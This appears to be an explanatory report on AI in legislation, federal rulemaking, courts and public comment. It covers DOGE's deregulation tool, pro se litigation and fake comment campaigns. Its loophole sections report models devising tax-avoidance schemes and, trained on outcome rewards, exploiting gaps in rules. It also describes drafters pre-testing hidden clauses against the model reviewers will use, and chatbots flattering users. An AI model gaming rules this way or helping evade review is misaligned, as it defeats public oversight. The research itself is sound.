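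The evidence that laws are growing more complex is weaker evidence of hidden favors. The 65% figure measures how precisely a law divides power among agencies and officials, and a precise law can be harder to abuse than a vague one, which lets an agency hand out favors later. Sanders and Schneier themselves consider the risks of AI-written law "not dramatically different" from today's. They also describe how AI could help reviewers. If an insurance bill repeats a list of disaster types many times and omits one type once, software can spot the omission that a tired reader would miss.

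A provision could also get into a bill without anyone in the legislature wanting it there. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that she worries about AI companies shaping their models' output to suit their own policy interests. If a model tended to suggest weaker definitions of "AI developer", for example, the same weakness could appear in bills in many states, and each sponsor would think of the draft as their own.

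### How often AI finds planted flaws

To test AI reviewers, Roy Choudhury and colleagues used an AI model to plant flaws in more than 7,500 contracts by removing terms, shifting definitions, breaking cross-references or adding contradictions. They then asked four models whether each contract contained a discrepancy. In one of the two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, flagged more than 90% of the altered contracts, but only about 48% of its answers were correct overall. Together, its scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. Some of those flags may have been justified, since real contracts contain ambiguities, but a reviewer that flags nearly every contract doesn't help a lawyer know where to look. When a flaw violated a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

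Larger models do much better when given the whole document. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contradiction, an exception in one section made a liability cap in another section worthless. Each passage was fine by itself. Nine of the ten AI systems tested, including versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions. Llama 3.3, the model family used in the audit of Greek laws, missed 96%.

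Fukui then divided each document among five copies of the same model and combined their reviews into one report. The nine stronger systems missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions. The section labels used for this division did not match the documents, so Fukui corrected them for two documents and reran the test with Claude Opus 4.7. It found 88% of the contradictions when one copy read everything and 15% when five copies shared the work. The copies did not know about each other and could not compare notes, so a better-organized team might do better. But an office that splits a bill among specialists, human or AI, can miss contradictions between their chapters unless someone also reads the chapters together.

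Even the better scores probably overstate how well these systems would find a provision that somebody had tried to hide. A reader can notice a contradiction because the two passages can't both be right, so a careful drafter would avoid one. The refinery exemption contradicts nothing, and a reader would see that it is odd only by checking it against a list of refineries.

### Searching tax law for loopholes

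Finding a loophole means working out what a text allows, whatever its drafters intended. The same skill helps a tax adviser who wants to exploit a loophole, a lobbyist who wants to plant one, and a legislative office that wants to close one.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known strategies for avoiding US taxes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the background facts and the goal, and asked for a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In it, a taxpayer and some partners join a fund that makes two opposite bets. The fund books the loss while the taxpayer owns most of the fund, and books the gain after the partners have put in more money.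 The taxpayer can claim most of the loss and pay tax on little of the gain.

The models were less reliable at recognizing a strategy that fails. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked three newer models whether it was at least "viable", meaning it might be good enough to avoid penalties. The models rated between 12 and 20 of the 36 as viable. None rated a broken strategy "correct", but this result is uninformative because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until none did. A tax office that used these models to find loopholes would still need an expert to identify the strategies that work, and such experts can charge more than $1,000 an hour.

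*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model finds loopholes without being asked to. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, including a US securities rule on trading by company insiders, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a small open-weight model in a simulation, rewarding it for good outcomes under each set of rules. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. Without the extra training, the same model found 54% when the researchers took as many answers from it, so the training added seven percentage points. The loopholes were public knowledge, and the model may have read about some of them before the experiment.

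Liu and colleagues also added a new rule each time the model found a loophole. The model kept finding others, often subtler ones. This is a reason for a legislature to search for loopholes before passing a law, though fixing the ones it finds will probably leave others.

A formal search could be more thorough. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translate legal rules into a language that planning software can use to explore what the rules permit. If the translation is accurate, the software won't miss a combination of rules because the wording is dull. But the translation takes a lot of work, and an error in it could suggest a false loophole or hide a real one.

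### When one reader is enough

Anyone hiding a provision in a public bill has to get it past every reader, and AI could give every interest group, journalist and citizen a capable reader. Suppose each reader has only a 5% chance of noticing a hidden clause. If 100 people read the bill independently, the chance that at least one notices is more than 99%. Most hidden clauses are also easy to explain once found. An opponent can put page 4 next to page 300, and anyone can see what the definition does.

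This is a strong reply for public texts, but the calculation assumes the readers are independent. If all 100 ask the same popular model the same question, their chance of finding the clause may be little better than one reader's. The drafter can also test the clause on that model first. Readers who use different models, or who know the refinery business, improve the odds far more than another hundred who repeat the same check.

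False alarms also use up the time before a vote. Suppose a tool catches 80% of hidden provisions but also flags 5% of innocent ones. In a bill with 10,000 provisions, it would produce about 500 false alarms. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 83 hours to check them, and the House had eight hours. Ten staff members could just about finish in that time if they did nothing else, but they would also have to recognize a hidden provision when they reached it.

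Finding a hidden provision also helps only if somebody listens to the warning. Boyle pointed out the AI clause before the House vote, and the bill passed anyway, but the Senate vote gave lawmakers another chance to change it. A government contract may have no such second stage, so even a hundred capable readers may come too late to prevent the deal, though they may still help to cancel or renegotiate it.

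Exposure deters drafters only if they lose something by it. Suppose a hidden clause would be worth $50 million to a company and has a 99% chance of being caught. If legislators would only delete the clause, the attempt is still worth $500,000 on average, far more than the cost of having AI draft it. A drafter could also plant several clauses and hope that one gets through. But if getting caught would cost the company $1 million in lost business, a single attempt would lose money on average.

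The penalty depends partly on whether anyone can trace the clause to its author. A contractor that plants a term in its own contract is easy to identify, and the agency can refuse to deal with it again. Members, staff and lobbyists may all work on a bill before a vote, and a sponsor whose clause is discovered can say it was a drafting error. Without a record of who proposed the wording, nobody may be able to disprove that.

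## Drafting speed and review time in government rulemaking

Reviewers need time to look for hidden clauses, missing precedents and doubtful forecasts, and some federal officials want agencies to write rules much faster. Whether reviewers would still have enough time depends on how many more rules they receive and how much AI speeds up their review.

### When a backlog forms

Suppose a typical rule takes *d* hours to draft and *r* hours to review, and that AI divides the drafting time by *a* and the review time by *b*. Review used to take *r*/*d* times as long as drafting. It now takes

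(*a*/*b*) × (*r*/*d*)

times as long. If AI makes drafting 20 times faster and review twice as fast, the burden of review relative to drafting grows tenfold.

Reviewers may still be able to keep up. An office that receives *n* rules a year and has *C* hours of staff time falls behind only when

*n* × *r*/*b* > *C*.

The speed of drafting, *a*, does not appear in this condition. Faster drafting overloads reviewers only if agencies use it to send them more rules. The figures below are for an imaginary office that has 10,000 hours a year and needed 100 hours per review before AI.

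| Situation | Rules per year | Hours per review | Hours needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 hours to spare |
| Review twice as fast, 50% more rules | 120 | 50 | 6,000 | 4,000 hours to spare |
| Review twice as fast, three times as many rules | 240 | 50 | 12,000 | Backlog grows by 40 rules a year |
| Review no faster, 50% more rules | 120 | 100 | 12,000 | Backlog grows by 20 rules a year |

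Drafts arrive unevenly, so delays start before an office runs out of hours to review them. In the standard textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average draft waits four times as long as a review takes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If AI drafts are longer and less reliable, so that each takes 120 hours to review instead of 100, the same 80 rules a year would keep the office busy 96% of the time. The average draft would then wait 24 times as long as a review takes.

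Deadlines can hide the overload. If the office in the third row had to finish all 240 reviews within the year, it would spend about 42 hours on each instead of 50. Its decisions would arrive on time, so outsiders would see no backlog.

Faster drafting lets an agency produce more rules, but how many more depends on how much of its staff time goes to drafting. Suppose a rule takes 2,000 hours, 500 of them for drafting. If AI makes drafting 20 times faster, the total falls to 1,525 hours, and the same staff can produce 31% more rules. Even if drafting took no time, they could produce only a third more.

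### Verification as the limiting resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but verifying the result still depends on people, whose time and experience are limited. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and they argue that "human verification bandwidth" replaces intelligence as the main limit on growth.

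Catalini and colleagues sort work by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to check. In rulemaking, correcting an outdated address in a regulation is cheap to automate and check. Rewriting a pollution standard is also becoming cheap to automate but remains expensive to check, a combination they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies have a reason to use unchecked work in this zone because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Agencies can have a similar incentive, since their leaders get credit for a quick repeal while the public lives with any mistakes.

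At a panel described in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the economist Ben Zipperer said that a company will lose sales if it replaces its workers with AI and lets quality slip, but "there's no profitability check on the public sector". Agencies do face lawsuits and elections, though someone must have a reason to sue, and one regulation seldom decides an election.

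In terms of the model above, Catalini and colleagues expect *a* to keep growing while *b* stays small. Their conclusion depends heavily on *b* staying small, but *b* would grow too if AI could do most of the checking. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because similar systems have similar blind spots. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own draft, but a weaker objection to software that looks up a citation in a database, because there is no reason to expect the lookup to repeat the drafter's mistake.

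They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge expert work partly by doing years of routine work, and companies are automating that work first. A lawyer who has never drafted a rule may be slow to notice what a draft lacks. So *C* could fall as AI spreads, even if an office kept the same number of staff.

### DOGE's 2.4 hours

DOGE offered agencies an AI tool that it claimed could cut the work of revoking a section of regulation from 36 staff hours to 2.4, almost exactly the kind of speedup that the model describes. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that DOGE prepared for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), breaks down the lawyers' share of those hours. DOGE assumed that without AI, lawyers spend 10 hours drafting the proposal, 10 analyzing and answering more than 100,000 public comments, and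 10 drafting the final rule. With the tool, these tasks would take 30, 12 and 30 minutes, respectively.

The software would do the writing, so nearly all the remaining time would be for checking. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* describes DOGE's plan as allowing 12 minutes of human review per proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment. But in the HUD slides, the 12 minutes are for the comments, or about 0.007 seconds for each of 100,000, and lawyers get half an hour with the proposal.

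DOGE expected the tool to group the comments by argument and lawyers to select the arguments they thought belonged in the final rule, without anyone reading the comments one by one. As with any AI summary of comments, the lawyers could not tell what the grouping had left out. DOGE's time figures are for one section, so a larger rule would get more time. A rule that revoked 100 sections would get 20 hours for comments, or 0.7 seconds per comment.

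The estimate for work without AI is just as odd, because ten hours for 100,000 comments allows about a third of a second per comment, which no lawyer could manage. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions about comments "wildly incorrect" because this work often took weeks, even on rules the department was rushing. The official was responding to a figure of 36 hours for comments alone, so the objection applies even more strongly to 10 hours.

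Silver, who thought DOGE's baseline was far too low, distinguishes writing a rule from the full rulemaking process. Writing can be quick, especially if the rule is short, but even a repeal must go through the other steps of notice and comment, and the agency must explain why it changed its position. If a proposal would heavily affect many small businesses, the CFPB must first convene a panel to hear from them and publish a report with two other agencies. Staff also have to negotiate with their own leaders, other offices and the people the rule affects, and Silver doubts that AI could take over those conversations.

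The percentage saved depends heavily on the baseline. DOGE's tool was supposed to save 33.6 hours per section, which is 93% of 36 hours. If revoking a section takes 360 hours and the tool still saves 33.6, the saving is only about 9%. AI might also shorten some of the work that DOGE left out. Silver thinks it would be useful for sorting comments and compiling the small-business report, which mostly follows a template. He worked on a 2017 rule on payday loans that drew more than 1.4 million comments, and the CFPB needed what he calls an army of contractors to process them.

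Faster drafting does not shorten the waiting periods in rulemaking. According to Government Executive (2025), repealing a regulation typically takes a year. For a significant rule, two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, a 30-day comment period and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect can total 240 days. Cutting both reviews to 28 days, as the White House did for most deregulatory actions, could save 124 of those days without any AI.

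### Deletion as the default

At HUD, each row of DOGE's spreadsheet showed one section of regulation, the tool's finding on whether a statute required it, and a recommendation to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. DOGE told reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Staff who agreed with a deletion only had to select "AGREE". Staff had to write three or four sentences of explanation if they wanted to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, but only one if they wanted to delete a section the tool would have kept.

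DOGE had a practical reason to ask for explanations, because the tool used them to draft the rule. But the form made agreeing with a deletion the quickest choice, which mattered especially to reviewers with hundreds of rows to finish. To be sure a section was unnecessary, a reviewer would have had to read the statute, and perhaps other laws, before selecting "AGREE". The spreadsheet would not show whether the reviewer had done this.

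The tool worked from the text of the statutes that each section cited as its authority, which should have made it less likely to invent law. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that it still misunderstood complex legal language at HUD. Some of DOGE's criteria also required more than legal reading. One was whether a regulation's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits, based on "a high-level policy consideration". Economists can take months to estimate the costs and benefits of a single rule, but reviewers had to judge the tool's answer from a row in a spreadsheet.

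Policy staff and lawyers were supposed to sign off on each section of the DOGE tool's drafts, and lawyers were instructed to edit the drafts before sending them to the White House. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the rubber-stamping they warn about may be unrealistic. They quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that people would still have to do "substantial work" after agencies had used every available AI tool. If so, 2.4 hours is a poor estimate of how long a rule would take.

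### Twenty minutes for a draft

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's AI model Gemini. According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ. We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone." He said a rule should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and he thought Gemini could produce the first draft in 20 minutes.

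Thirty days may be enough for a simple rule. It contains about 21 working days, so a team of five people who worked on nothing else would have 840 hours for checking and revision. If the same team worked on 20 drafts at once, it would have 42 hours for each. Issuing many rules at once would therefore use up the time saved by drafting each one in 20 minutes.

The department had demonstrated the idea in December to more than 100 employees. Some recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that most of a rule's preamble was "word salad". The preamble is where an agency gives its reasons, and judges rely on it when they decide whether a rule is arbitrary. One employee recalled that Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text, which is the legally binding part.

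Three people who were there said the presenter showed little concern about invented material, since the staff would catch it. One employee concluded that their future job would be "to proofread this machine product". Others objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake in a transportation rule could lead to injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

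Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Federal Transit Administration, said at a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Catalini and colleagues also regard people as the bottleneck, but they conclude that society should invest in more and better checking.

Tech Policy Press published an argument that the department's leaders seemed to accept legal and policy risk in exchange for speed. That could be a rational choice for an agency that cares mainly about how many rules it changes. Suppose it could issue 20 careful rules a year, of which 18 survive in court, or 100 hasty ones, of which 50 survive. The hasty approach changes nearly three times as many rules. But some companies will have spent money complying with the 50 rules that failed, and some of the surviving rules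 may be bad ones that nobody had the money or motive to challenge.

### What agencies published

DOGE planned to list about 100,000 federal regulations, half of the total by its count, and have agencies rescind them by January 2026. Even at 2.4 hours per regulation, the work would have taken 240,000 hours, or about 120 full-time workers for a year. Ascher and Lewis noted that the large number of drafts expected at the White House review office in the fall of 2025 had not yet appeared. The 43-day government shutdown that began on October 1 may explain part of the delay.

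The flood of rules had not appeared a year later either. Leahey's (2026) monthly column, *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, reports how many rules the government publishes in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. Because of the shutdown, Leahey suggests comparing October 2026 with October 2024.

| Month | Final rules | Proposed rules | Documents marked significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 239 | 127 | 34 |
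| September 2026 | 216 | 142 | 21 |
| October 2024 | 275 | 126 | 41 |
| October 2026 | 234 | 139 | 22 |

In the two 2026 months combined, agencies published 12% fewer final rules than in the comparison months, 11% more proposed rules and 43% fewer documents marked significant. These samples are small, and the number of final rules fell from 281 in August 2026 to 216 in September, a bigger change than either month's year-over-year change. The counts also give a Coast Guard security zone in a harbor the same weight as a national safety standard, so one enormous repeal would barely change the totals.

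The rise in proposals could be an early sign of faster drafting. If repealing a rule takes a year, agencies that began using AI in early 2026 would have published more proposals by the fall but few extra final rules. But the increase is about 14 proposals a month, which could have many causes and is far smaller than the 15-fold increase in output that DOGE had promised.

DOGE's tool could also draft direct final rules, which skip the proposal and take effect unless someone files a significant objection. DOGE recommended them for routine deletions, so a wave of AI-assisted repeals should have included many, but Leahey counted three in September 2026. Agencies can also save time by skipping public comment altogether. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the administration had done this repeatedly, and that in one case the president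 declared in an executive order that loosening limits on showerheads needed no comment period.

The number of published rules could be low because agencies sent few drafts or because the review office was holding many. If AI had produced more drafts than reviewers could handle, the number of significant rules published might have fallen just as the table shows. Ruling this out would require comparing how many drafts entered White House review with how many left it. Low output in the fall of 2026 is good evidence that the plans had not yet led to more published rules, but weaker evidence that reviewers were keeping up.

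### Looking for a rule that AI wrote

No one has publicly confirmed that AI wrote a published federal regulation, and no court is known to have struck one down because AI wrote it. The closest candidate is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that the Transportation Department had used AI to draft, according to an employee who spoke to ProPublica, but it was still unpublished in January 2026. DOGE claimed that the CFPB had used DOGE's tool to write "100% of deregulations", but it did not name a rule in the passage Silver quotes.

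AI may have helped write published rules without the public knowing. In May 2026, a person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the *Federal Register* showed whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule because of the tool. HUD's public list of its AI uses does not mention the tool. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the department withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE had used AI to choose regulations to change, under an exemption meant for candid staff discussions.

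The agencies are more open about using AI on public comments. A Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI to categorize comments and detect their tone. At the panel covered by Government Executive, regulation professor Cary Coglianese said contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand.

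The best-documented use of AI in rulemaking helps agencies read criticism faster. In the model, this is a gain in *b* if staff spend the time they save on the strongest objections. Counting supporters and opponents is less useful, because one engineer's comment pointing out a flaw in a braking standard may matter more than 10,000 comments from people who dislike it.

The closest court case concerns grant notices, which set conditions for federal funding but are not regulations. In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked new conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had placed on teen pregnancy prevention grants. Of seven articles HHS had cited, two appeared to be invented and three others did not exist in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Cooper inferred that AI was involved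 from the errors themselves, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Anyone at HHS could have looked up the seven articles in an hour. Either nobody did, or nobody acted on the result, so slow checking was not the problem. The judge relied mainly on problems other than the bad citations. Public Citizen quotes him as finding that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective, according to evidence HHS had not rebutted, and that HHS had not explained its new criteria. The policy would probably have been legally vulnerable even if every citation had been accurate.

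The ruling also came too late for some of the people affected. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that HHS had canceled funding for more than 50 programs in June and that the court did not restore it.

### Fewer people to check

An office that loses staff can fall behind even if it receives no extra rules. The imaginary office in the first table had 10,000 hours a year and needed 8,000. If it lost a fifth of its reviewers, it would have no slack, and AI would have to make each review 25% faster to restore the old margin.

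The Transportation Department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees (about 7%) in the first year of President Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. The loss of attorneys probably matters more for rulemaking than the overall loss, because the department's plan relies on staff to catch Gemini's mistakes, and the people who know the statutes best are hard to replace. A newly hired lawyer can proofread a draft on pipeline safety within a week but may need years to recognize that it omits a requirement the department adopted after an explosion.

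These figures don't cover the White House review office, and it is unclear how its staffing has changed. The office now reviews drafts from agencies that used to be independent and has less time to review most deregulatory drafts, but agencies published fewer significant rules in the fall of 2026. If the office has kept its staff and has no hidden backlog, its reviewers may have had more hours per rule than before.

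## Courts and public consultations under a larger volume of text

By the fall of 2026, courts and other bodies that check governments were already receiving more text, although federal agencies had not published a large volume of AI-drafted rules. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identified 84 cases in 11 countries where officials or reputable outsiders blamed AI for a surge in what people submitted to a public service. Submissions had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Courts and legal services made up the largest group. The cases show that many institutions report the problem, but they do not establish that AI caused every surge, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

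### Lawsuits without lawyers

The most detailed figures come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits and mass litigation over matters such as product recalls. The share of these cases involving a pro se litigant, someone who appears without a lawyer, stayed at about 11% for almost two decades and then rose quickly.

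| Year | Pro se share of cases | Pro se cases | Sampled complaints with AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | About 11% | 23,210 a year | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case figures are for fiscal years, which begin in October, and the last column is for calendar years.

Nearly all the growth came from people who chose to sue. The number of cases with a pro se plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with a pro se defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The increase was largest in kinds of cases that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights suits, where writing the complaint is much of the work. Cases in fields such as patents, which need experts and years of argument, barely increased.

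Every motion, response and order in a lawsuit adds an entry to the court's docket, so a case keeps producing work after it is filed. Pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Most of the increase came from a larger number of cases. Entries per pro se case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that each court had about 87% more of these cases. In cases with lawyers, entries per case also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. An entry can be a one-line notice or a 60-page motion, so these counts don't measure how many hours judges spent.

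Shah and Levy found that pro se cases were ending about as quickly as in 2015–2019. They compared the share of cases that ended within 180 days, using only cases filed at least 180 days before their data stopped. Averaging the length of recent cases that had already ended would have made courts look faster than they were, because the slower cases were still open. For example, if half of all cases end after six months and half after 18, the only cases filed a year ago that have ended are those that took six months.

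Because the share of pro se cases closed within 180 days held steady while the number of cases almost doubled, courts were closing more than 4,000 a quarter within that time instead of about 2,000. Congress sets the number of judges and has added few since 1990. Judges and clerks must therefore have worked longer, taken time from other cases, or spent less time on each pro se case. The records can't show which. If they spent less time on each case, outsiders would see no backlog, as with a review office that meets its deadlines by shortening its reviews.

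### AI or hard times

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study attributes the increase to AI when it could have other causes. Shah and Levy argue only that the pattern is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role". They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without them for comparison.

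Debt is one rival explanation. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This would explain an increase in pro se defendants, but their number fell. Financial hardship can also create plaintiffs, such as homeowners who sue to stop a foreclosure. According to the response, pro se filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the time of the financial crisis.

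The response's political explanation fits the rise in plaintiffs better. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70% of its attorneys. Some people those offices would once have protected may have sued on their own. But the pro se share had already reached 14.5% by September 2024, before Trump returned to office.

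For more direct evidence of AI use, Shah and Levy took 200 complaints from each year since 2019 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. Georgetown Law replies that such programs are unreliable, because they have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and that the benchmark the study cites did not include legal text. But Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 36 it flagged among 200 from early 2026. Georgetown Law also notes that detectors often miss AI text that someone has reworded, but this would mean that the true share is higher than 18%. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 24%.

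The sample can't show how many pro se litigants use AI. The response treats all 1,600 complaints as written by people without lawyers, but lawyers wrote many of them. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, since the public archive depends on uploads from attorneys, journalists and researchers.

AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured how much. The cause makes little difference to a court's current workload, because the court has to deal with a complaint whatever led someone to write it, but it matters more for future workload. If AI is the main cause, filings could keep growing as more people learn to use it, whereas filings driven mainly by debt and weak federal enforcement could fall when those conditions change.

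### More citations and more dismissals

*The New Pro Se* examines 12,842 individual pro se complaints in two large categories, civil rights and a mixed group called "other statutory". It scores each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so a high score does not prove that AI wrote a complaint. High scores became more common after ChatGPT's release, and the increase equals 13.9% of the complaints not written on a court's standard form.

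The flagged complaints looked more professional than other recent ones. They typically contained six citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, so a 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations instead of 22. Since chatbots sometimes invent cases, someone has to look up all 30. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. About 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others.

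One possible reason is that a federal complaint survives mainly by stating facts that make the claim plausible, and chatbots are better at supplying citations than at setting out what happened to a particular person. Because chatbots make drafting easier, people may also file weak cases they would once have dropped. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could convince someone that a weak claim is strong. The study could not separate these explanations.

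Part of the gap may exist because the study compared only cases that had ended. The study reports that many recent cases were still pending, and the recent cases that had ended were disproportionately ones that judges dismissed quickly. AI-style complaints became more common over the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average and more affected by this bias. Comparing flagged and unflagged cases filed in the same month, over the same number of days, would remove the problem.

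Even before chatbots, pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes since then among pro se cases that ended within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%, while other losses fell from 19% to 13%. These small changes are compatible with flagged complaints doing worse. If about one complaint in seven is AI-written and those complaints are dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

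Georgetown Law cites the fall in losses and the rise in settlements to argue that calling these cases a "burden" is unfair, but it leaves out dismissals, which are also defeats for most plaintiffs. Dismissals and other losses together fell only from 79% to 76%, and a change in the kinds of cases people bring could explain that. Its argument that lawyers also add to courts' workload is better supported. By Shah and Levy's figures, cases with lawyers on both sides account for about 41% of the growth in civil filings.

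The number of settlements changed much more than the share of cases that settled. Pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If most of these plaintiffs would not have sued without a chatbot, several hundred people a quarter got something from a defendant that they otherwise wouldn't have, though the records don't show what. Over the same period, quick dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, and a judge had to deal with each one.

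### What people use chatbots for

Litigants could also use AI to check documents, including their own. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) covers 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for a real legal problem. In 118 posts they used it to draft something, such as a letter or a court filing, and in 49 to review documents. Many did both. About 17% said they had checked the AI's answers by asking another model, looking at a legal source or consulting a professional. In 30 threads, people asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still act on the replies.

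These numbers are consistent with the worry that AI speeds up drafting more than checking, but they are weak evidence for it. They reflect what people chose to write about, not how much time AI saved them, and someone who checked an answer may not have mentioned it. People who post about legal problems on Reddit may also differ from others with legal problems.

Drafting was often a way to stand up to someone more powerful. In 68 of the posts, the opponent was a company or another institution. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. The landlord may have seen that the tenant was right, or may have found it easier to give in than to check. Owens and colleagues suspect that looking like a legal letter can make a letter effective even when its argument is unsound. If so, easy drafting can give people an advantage because the letter is hard for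 the recipient to check.

### Twenty thousand emails

Unlike lawsuits, comments on a proposed US regulation need an answer only if they are significant, so a million copies of one objection need only one answer.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many of them in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. One college student submitted 7.7 million against repeal, using software that made up names. Both did this without a chatbot. The FCC repealed the rules and said that comments without substance had not stopped it from finding and addressing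 the important issues.

Fake comments do more damage when officials judge public opinion by the number of comments. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality in much of Southern California considered rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda draw only a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns.

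It is uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive confirmed the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages but denied that it used them in this campaign. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, genuine responses from 4% of them would account for all the emails.

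Staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails to check whether the senders were real. Five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more or less likely to reply than others. The agency still could not tell how many of the 20,000 emails were fake, although sending them had taken one contractor.

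The effect on the vote is also hard to isolate. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he had reason to exaggerate his success. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalized gas appliances. Two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes for the rules to pass.

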